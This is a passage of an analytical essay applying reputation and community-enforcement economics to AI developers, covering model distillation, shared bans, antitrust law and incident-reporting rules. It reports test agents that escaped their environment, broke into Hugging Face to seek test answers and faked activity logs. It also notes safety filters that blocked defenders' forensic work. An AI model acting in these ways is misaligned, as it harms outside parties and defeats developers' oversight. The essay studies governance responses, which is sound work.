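Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large population meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma. In each period, some members leave and newcomers replace them. Anyone can take a new name for free, so nobody can tell a newcomer from a cheat who has come back, and any kindness to newcomers also benefits cheats.

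The population can still cooperate if established players exploit each newcomer at first, while he cooperates with them, and treat him well once he has earned a good reputation. A cheat then gains little from changing his name because he would be exploited as a newcomer again. Honest newcomers are exploited too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that when players can change names freely and occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium supports significantly more cooperation in a large population.

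Suppose a customer can gain 10 by copying a model, and a new account costs him 1. He will copy the model, accept the ban and open another account unless he would lose at least 9 more by returning. The developer could impose that loss by giving every new customer slow or limited service for a while, which resembles the staged access that Anthropic offers for some models. But an honest start-up would lose 9 as well. An entry fee of 9 would have the same drawback, and Friedman and Resnick point out that it would shut out people who expect to gain less than the fee.

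Identity checks can make it expensive for cheats to return while costing honest customers less. An honest company might spend 1 to show its registration documents. A banned company would need a false or borrowed identity, which might cost 10. The developer could then give new customers full access straight away.

Anthropic's report of 24,000 fraudulent accounts shows how much this could matter. If each account cost $5 to open, the total would be $120,000. At $500 each, it would be $12 million. These prices are invented, and a company that would otherwise spend far more on research could find even $12 million worth paying. The distillers could also send more requests through fewer accounts, but each account would then be easier to spot.

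Anthropic says it has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. Honest members of these groups are likely to have little business history to show. The fraudulent accounts were spread across cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own service, so if only Anthropic ran checks, fraudsters could still get in through the cloud platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the largest of these platforms and all belong to the Forum, so it is a sensible place to agree on what a check should establish.

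Friedman and Resnick also describe a way to keep people's identities private. A trusted body gives each person one free pseudonym that they can never replace, using encryption so that nobody can connect it with their real name. If such a body gave one to each AI customer, developers could warn one another about a pseudonym without learning who was behind it. This would work less well for companies than for individuals, because the owners of a banned company can start a new one, so the body would have to find out who owned each company.

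### When the warning is wrong

Permanent bans do more harm to an honest company that developers flag by mistake than to a network of fraudulent accounts, because the network can open new accounts but the company can't easily give up the name its customers know. Toner told the Senate that many methods of stopping distillation and other misuse are likely to flag legitimate activity as well. For example, a university comparing several models might send thousands of similar prompts to each.

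Most warnings can be wrong even if the detection system rarely makes mistakes. Suppose three developers serve the same million customers, of whom 1,000 are distilling. Each developer's system catches 90 per cent of distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. Each developer flags 900 distillers and 4,995 innocent customers, so about 15 per cent of its flags are right.

The effect of sharing depends on how many flags it takes to ban a customer everywhere. The table assumes that the three systems make their mistakes independently.

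| Rule | Distillers banned | Innocent customers banned | Share of bans that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer acts only on its own flags | 900 at each developer | 4,995 at each developer | 15% |
| One flag bans a customer everywhere | 999 | 14,910 | 6% |
| Two flags ban a customer everywhere | 972 | 75 | 93% |

If one flag is enough to cut off a customer, sharing catches almost every distiller but triples the number of innocent customers who lose service, and each of them loses all three suppliers. If it takes two flags, sharing greatly reduces the number of mistakes. Anthropic used other companies' observations to confirm who was behind a campaign, which is closer to the two-flag rule.

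In practice the mistakes would not be fully independent. A university that looks suspicious to Anthropic may look suspicious to OpenAI and Google for the same reason. If all three systems always flagged the same innocent customers, requiring two flags would still ban all 4,995 of them. Developers should therefore share the evidence behind each flag, since two flags based on the same odd pattern may be only one piece of evidence.

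Wrongful bans also add up if they are permanent. If each developer had a 0.5 per cent chance every year of wrongly flagging each innocent customer, about 14 per cent of innocent customers would be banned after ten years under the one-flag rule. With one-year bans, only about 1.5 per cent would be banned at any time.

Appeals would correct many of the mistakes, but someone has to review them. Under the one-flag rule, all 15,909 banned customers might appeal, including the distillers. If each review cost $200, an invented figure, the developers would spend about $3.2 million. If reviewers reached the right answer nine times in ten, they would restore about 13,400 innocent customers and readmit about 100 distillers. Nearly 1,500 innocent customers would remain banned. The two-flag rule would leave only 1,047 cases to review, so the developers could spend much more time on each.

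To appeal, a customer also has to know what he is accused of. Developers may not want to explain, because a real distiller could use the explanation to avoid detection next time. They could instead show the evidence to an independent reviewer, who would tell the customer only the result.

Temporary bans would spare innocent customers some of the harm even without a review, but they would also deter less. Suppose that access to the models is worth 2 a year to a customer, net of its price, and he discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. He would lose 20 from a permanent ban. If he could gain 5 by distilling and had a 90 per cent chance of being caught, a four-year ban would be enough to deter him, because he would lose about 6.3 from it and 0.9 × 6.3 is 5.7. An innocent customer who was banned would also lose 6.3 instead of 20. But if the gain from distilling were 15, the ban would have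 to last 19 years.

These figures apply only if the banned customer cannot come back under another name. If he can, a longer ban does little to deter him and still harms innocent customers. Developers should therefore improve identity checks before they lengthen bans.

### Sharing facts and refusing to deal

American antitrust law treats warning competitors about a customer differently from agreeing with them to stop serving that customer. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to tell one another about contractors who obtained cement by fraud and customers behind on their bills. The evidence did not show that the cement makers had agreed on how to treat those customers. If competitors agree to refuse someone's business, courts may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

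Ali and Miller's equilibrium can comply with antitrust law in principle, since each seller can decide independently to avoid a buyer who is likely to cheat him. The same is true of distillation, because each developer has its own reason to ban a customer who copies its model. It would be legally riskier for developers to agree to refuse anyone a member reported, or to punish a member that kept serving that customer. Yet they might need such an agreement to deal with scams and other misuse where the customer remains profitable. Antitrust law is therefore the greatest obstacle in cases where developers have the least reason of their own to refuse service.

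Sharing information can by itself also cause trouble if it helps competitors coordinate their prices or plans. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, proposes judging an exchange by whether the information is strategic or routine, current or old, and specific to one company or combined and anonymous. ITIF wants the agencies to presume that an exchange is lawful if it is safe on all three counts. A useful warning about a customer would probably fall outside that presumption, because it has to be current and specific. Falling outside the presumption would not make the warning illegal, and developers could lower the risk by leaving out what the customer is paying and building.

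American authorities have given developers little specific guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing information about cyber threats. Congress enacted a similar protection in 2015, but Just Security argues that it does not cover the newer risks from AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress had extended that law only to the end of September 2026. In late 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

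The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* asked whether the two agencies should issue new guidance. In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The same month, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quoted Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, who wanted a strong American AI industry but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". In his June testimony, Meserole asked for clear rules on what companies could share and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. When Just Security's article appeared in August, the agencies had still not issued guidance on AI security.

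Later official statements were more hostile, but they concerned agreements to slow AI development. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration also complained about a coordinated slowdown. Neither statement shows that officials object to warnings about fraudulent customers.

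The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that U.S. senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would protect companies that share information in good faith and solely to reduce certain AI security risks. A company that relied on this protection would have to prove its good faith and its purpose. The risks include distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by a company one of them controls, if the distillation poses a significant threat to national security. The bill probably wouldn't protect sharing information about an American start-up that distilled Claude just to save money, or about an ordinary scammer.

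The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit boycotts. A separate clause would let companies agree to limit the release or use of AI to reduce the same risks, if they first notified the Justice Department. Because the warning about boycotts does not mention that clause, developers might argue that a joint ban on a dangerous customer was a permitted limit on use, but a court could well decide that Congress had meant only limits on the models themselves. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

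Antitrust specialists tend to prefer guidance to an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of them about competitors that coordinate the release of new AI capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption, but the most common view was that guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that restricted competition. Several suggested that companies ask the antitrust agencies for an opinion on a specific plan. Just Security objects that such opinions often take months, by which time a distiller may have all the answers it wants.

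Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. A customer who lost service from several developers within a few days could also sue, and the outcome would probably depend on whether each developer had decided independently.

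## Reports of misbehaviour by AI developers

When a developer misbehaves, outsiders may see the damage without knowing who caused it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face caught the attack and told the public within days, but it didn't know whose agents they were until OpenAI said five days later that they were its own. An AI developer's victims may have to wait for the developer to admit responsibility, whereas buyers in Ali and Miller's market could punish a seller without her help because each buyer knew who had cheated him.

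### A record that never gets worse

In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studies what happens when people control their own records. In the model, members of two large populations meet in random pairs. Each meeting produces a signal about what each player did, which that player can add to his record or erase. His next partner sees the record but not how long he has been playing, how many people he has dealt with or when each signal arose. Pei compares this with Yelp, a review site on which restaurants sometimes pay customers to remove bad reviews. Diners can see how many reviews a restaurant has but not how many people ate there.

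Pei proves that if cheating is always the better choice in a single meeting, players who live long enough will cheat almost all the time in every equilibrium, however patient they are.

This happens because a player who cheats can erase the signal and leave his prospects as they were, so the fear of a bad record cannot restrain him. He will cooperate only to improve his record, and there is a limit to how good his prospects can become. Once he is close to that limit, another good mark is worth less than what he gives up to earn it, and he cheats from then on.

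The proof puts a number on this. Suppose two honest players each earn 1, two cheats each earn 0, and a player who cheats an honest partner earns 2 while the partner loses 1. Honesty therefore costs 1 at every meeting. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff next period, allowing for both impatience and the chance of leaving the game, and let π₁, π₂ and so on be the chances that a player is honest in each period of his life. Honesty in period k must raise his expected average payoff by at least π_k(1 − δ)/δ. That average can never rise by more than 3, the gap between the best and worst results of a meeting, so

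π₁ + π₂ + π₃ + … ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose players value next period's payoff at 0.9 of this period's when they are sure to survive. If they last 100 periods on average, the limit is about 25 honest periods, or a quarter of an average life. If they last 1,000 periods, the limit rises only to about 27, less than 3 per cent of an average life. In most repeated games a longer life makes cooperation easier, but in Pei's model it mainly adds periods of cheating.

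Players with very short lives do not cooperate either, since they have little future to work for. Players with lives of intermediate length can sometimes cooperate, if a player gives up less by cooperating with a cheat than with an honest partner. In Pei's example, newcomers cooperate with established players, who have cooperated at least once and now cheat everyone. This works only while there are not too many established players. It also does not suit most markets, because buyers want to buy more from sellers they trust. If the buyers' own records do not depend on what sellers do, Pei finds that sellers who can erase signals never supply good products, except in equilibria that small private differences in payoffs would destroy.

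A developer that chooses which of its own incidents to publish has similar control over its record. But Pei's model has so many players that none meets the same partner twice, while a developer's customers come back and remember how it treated them. Pei notes that small communities can cooperate without records, through contagion.

His proof also requires a record to look the same whether a player erased a signal or had no dealings at all. This condition fits product launches poorly, because everyone knows when OpenAI releases a model and customers would notice if it published no safety report. It fits internal tests much better. Outsiders do not know how many tests a developer runs, so they cannot tell a month in which it hid an incident from one in which nothing went wrong. Requiring developers to publish a statement every month, even to say that nothing had happened, would help because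 making a false statement is riskier than staying silent.

### Who disclosed the Hugging Face breach

Pei's players control everything in their records, but other people can add to a developer's. In the Hugging Face case, the victim spoke first.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. The table shows how the news became public.

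| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | To whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The public and law enforcement | An unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face and the public | The agents belonged to OpenAI |
| 27 July | Hugging Face | The public | A detailed timeline of the attack |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The public | The agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
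| 26 August | OpenAI | The public | One of its teams had seen warning signs in late May |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups | The public | An independent study of the agents' behaviour |
| 16 November | California's attorney general | The public, through a lawsuit | An allegation of at least 80 incidents |

Hugging Face had its own reasons to report the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises users to replace their access tokens and says the company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. But reporting the attack also meant admitting that someone had broken in, which could have lost the company business. A victim with fewer users to warn might have kept quiet, like a buyer who gains more from hiding a bad deal than from reporting it.

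On its own, this report could not lead anyone to shun OpenAI, because Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used. Others can shun a cheater only if a witness reports honestly and can identify the cheater. Victims will often be unable to do so, because AI agents can act through rented computers and other people's accounts.

OpenAI might have confessed because it expected someone to find out anyway. Suppose a developer would lose 10 through legal trouble and lost business if it confessed, and 40 if it stayed silent and was later exposed. It should expect to lose less by confessing if the chance of exposure is more than one in four. Hugging Face had already published what it knew, gone to law enforcement and brought in forensic specialists, all of which must have raised that chance. A victim's report can therefore encourage a developer to confess even if the victim doesn't know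 which developer was responsible.

OpenAI (2026) gave a different reason in its first statement, saying it was sharing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened. Both motives may have played a part. The order of events does not show that OpenAI would have stayed silent if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, because OpenAI may not have known about the attack until then. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day.

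The later account also included facts missing from the first. In July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. In August, it added that in late May one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July had not understood how serious this was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI had not said in its first statement which data the agents had reached or how long they had had access.

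OpenAI was under pressure to say more. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences. OpenAI had already admitted Hugging Face to a programme that offers its models with fewer restrictions. The risk of losing that access might have given Hugging Face a reason to stay quiet, but it evidently did not stop Delangue from making demands in public. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that 15 states also pressed the company for answers.

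Early reports contained a mistake that could have hurt a bystander, even though everyone was trying to be accurate. News stories said the agents had entered the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Hugging Face then corrected its own account to say that the agents had used an application belonging to one of Modal's customers and had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. A customer who stopped using Modal after the first story would have punished the wrong company for poor security.

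### Outside reviewers and other incidents

METR and Redwood Research could examine evidence that no victim had, but OpenAI limited their review. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could look at evidence from only 18 days, 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected odd behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess its safeguards, how well it had investigated or whether it had fixed the problem. Customers could therefore learn a good deal from their report about the agents' behaviour, but much less about OpenAI's own conduct.

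A developer that sets the limits of an investigation into itself has a conflict of interest, as Petra would if she investigated her own contractors. It can influence the findings without corrupting the reviewers, by choosing which questions they ask. A reviewer that refuses these limits may get no access, and one that hopes for more work may be reluctant to insist on wider ones.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had entered outside companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases that Anthropic made public between 30 July and 9 September. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that an Anthropic model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests. The institute was partly reporting on itself, since it had run the test with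 internet access enabled.

The press found at least one case that a developer had not announced. According to Mission Local, agents hijacked a German website in May, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the incident only months later. In November, the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but had not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

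These cases show that developers sometimes report on themselves, which Pei's long-lived players have no reason to do when the news is bad. We cannot tell what share of incidents they report. A count of 80 could mean that OpenAI's agents escaped unusually often, or that OpenAI searched its records more thoroughly than its rivals. If customers treat a long list as proof of carelessness, they punish the company that searches most thoroughly, which gives every developer a reason to search less.

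*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the state to strengthen its AI safety law. A developer that has already disclosed its incidents would benefit if rivals had to disclose theirs, because customers could then compare them fairly. That could be true even if OpenAI also sincerely wants more safety.

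### What the law makes developers report

California already had a reporting law when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but officials said it did not cover the attack. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

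The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth more than $1 billion in a single incident. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

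At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The attack comes closest to the fourth category. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to make agents deceive the company. But METR published that finding after the hearing, and a lawyer could still argue that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

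*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, treats this as a flaw in the rules. It points out that the public learned of that year's incidents from researchers, developers, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that developers also report near misses and incidents that arise in training, testing and internal use, a rule that would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

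Other GovAI proposals would make reports more reliable. Independent investigators would examine serious cases, developers would have to preserve specified data, and better methods of tracing agents would help victims find out who was responsible. GovAI also proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. In the earlier example, if a developer lost 4 by confessing instead of 10, it would be willing to confess when it saw a one in ten chance of exposure, rather than one in four.

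Customers would learn very little even from a report that met California's threshold. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, but only with anonymous, combined figures. A customer could learn from it how many incidents developers had reported, but not how many involved its own supplier.

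Customers cannot ostracise a developer over a report that only a regulator reads. Suppose a developer can save 50 by skimping on the safeguards around its tests, and each customer is worth 10 to it in future profit. If customers are certain to hear about the resulting incident, the developer is deterred if it would lose more than five of them. If there is only a one in ten chance that they hear, it is deterred only if it would lose more than 50 customers when they do. If only the regulator hears, no customers leave, and only official penalties can deter the developer.

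Those penalties are small under California's law. The law can fine a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. It penalises developers for failing to report an incident or for breaking their own published safety plans, so a developer that follows its plan and reports on time owes nothing under this law, however much damage its agents do.

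However, secrecy may help the regulator learn more, because a developer that will not lose customers by reporting has less reason to hide an incident. The state can then act on what it learns, and its action may become public. California's attorney general sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair-competition law, and customers learned from his announcement about incidents that no report under Senate Bill 53 had revealed to them. Publishing each report after the developer has had time to fix the problem might keep much of this advantage while still letting customers know which developers to avoid.

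New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. A short deadline helps the state respond to an attack in progress. It does less to deter misbehaviour, because a customer who never sees the report doesn't benefit from the state receiving it 12 days sooner.

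Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor may find an incident that the developer missed or hid, so this law relies less on developers to report their own incidents than California's does. The audits would support ostracism only if customers could read the auditors' conclusions and the auditors did not face limits like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research.

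The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the European rules are somewhat broader than California's. But GovAI notes that the rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with others. Rivals and customers may therefore hear nothing unless the developer or the authorities decide to tell them.

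The Frontier Model Forum cannot fill this gap as it stands. The Forum's slides distinguish sharing, which goes in several directions between companies and others, from reporting, which typically goes from a company to an authority. According to the slides, the Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

Employees could tell the authorities what their company has left out. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not protect them if they tell customers or journalists, so the employee who knows most about misbehaviour may have no safe way to warn the market.

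### Can customers speak up and leave?

Hugging Face itself discovered the attack, so it had no duty to OpenAI to keep its findings secret. A deployer often learns about a vendor's failings in a private audit or a conversation with the vendor's staff, and its contract may forbid it to disclose them, as OpenAI's audit terms do. Even customers who are free to speak may have little to report, because they can rarely tell which model they are getting.

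A contract could let customers report specified facts to each other, such as a data leak or an unannounced change of model. The vendor could ask for a few days' notice to correct errors and fix any weakness that attackers might exploit. This would restore some of the freedom that Ali and Miller's buyers have, without letting customers publish everything they learn about the vendor's business.

A warning also has to make other customers fear for themselves, as it did among Greif's merchants. Ostracism is therefore weak when the people harmed are not the people who can withhold their business. OpenAI said that the July attack had not affected its customers' data or its products. A bank that uses ChatGPT might still worry that a company careless about its tests will be careless about bank records, but it might equally conclude that what happened to Hugging Face doesn't put it at risk.

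Customers who want to leave a vendor need an alternative they can afford to switch to. Suppose a deployer expects a vendor's misconduct to cost it 2 a year, a present value of 20 at a discount rate of 10 per cent. It will stay if rebuilding its product around another model would cost 30, even if it fully believes the warning, but it will leave if it has already tested a second model and could switch for 5. A customer that can leave cheaply also has less to fear from retaliation for speaking out.

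During the attack, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intruders' activity with commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, but the models' safety filters blocked much of the work. Its staff then switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which they ran on their own computers. They advised others to have such a model tested and ready before they need it. The advice was about emergencies, but following it also makes a company less dependent on any one vendor. Most deployers would find the switch harder, because few have as much experience with open-weight models as Hugging Face.

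Even a few customers who can leave help restrain a vendor that has to cheat its customers one at a time. But a developer that tests carelessly or quietly moves all its customers to a cheaper model saves money across the whole business at once, like the agent who could rob every merchant on the same day. Losing ten customers out of a thousand is trivial compared with that saving.

Public databases can help customers who have no witness of their own. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, collects accounts of harm involving AI and lists the companies alleged to have developed and deployed each system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents in news stories. Developers cannot delete entries from either, so they have less control over their records than Pei's players do.

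However, these databases mostly contain what somebody has already made public. They would not have included the warning signs inside OpenAI in May, which everyone outside the company missed. They are also little help in estimating how often a developer's systems cause harm, because a company with a billion users will appear in the news more often than one with a thousand, even if its products are safer. A customer can use a database to check whether a vendor has a history of a particular problem, but a count of entries is a poor way to choose between vendors.

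### The developers' own standards body

In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's provisional name. It also says that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

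The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, to which Wells Fargo allegedly sent false reports. As of late September, the plan did not say how the new body would enforce its standards.

The government's position then seems to have shifted. At the start of October, Duball wrote in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. Official backing might give an industry body more authority, but under a self-regulatory framework the companies would still do much of the enforcement themselves.

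Such a body could solve several of the problems the Hugging Face case exposed. It could choose the investigators and decide what they examine, rather than leaving those choices to the developer under suspicion. It could require all its members to report the same kinds of incident, so that candid companies would not look worse than secretive ones. It could also publish the results under each developer's name, which California's yearly summary will not do. FINRA does something similar for brokers, with a public register where investors can look up a broker's disciplinary history.

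The body would be less reliable if it depended on the three companies to report on each other. Each can gain by cutting corners on safety, so each may prefer to overlook a rival's lapse, hoping the rival will overlook its own. A certified auditor has no model to release, so it is more like the buyer who cannot cheat. But an auditor that the developer hires and pays may go easy on it to keep the work. The body could pay auditors from a common fund and assign them at random, although its members would still control the fund.

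A promise to publish reports would also be harder to keep than a promise to collect them, because the members would decide the rules and each would know that the next embarrassing report might be about itself. FINRA can enforce its decisions because federal law requires most brokerage firms to belong to it and a federal agency oversees it. A developer, by contrast, could leave a voluntary body as soon as an unfavourable report was due.
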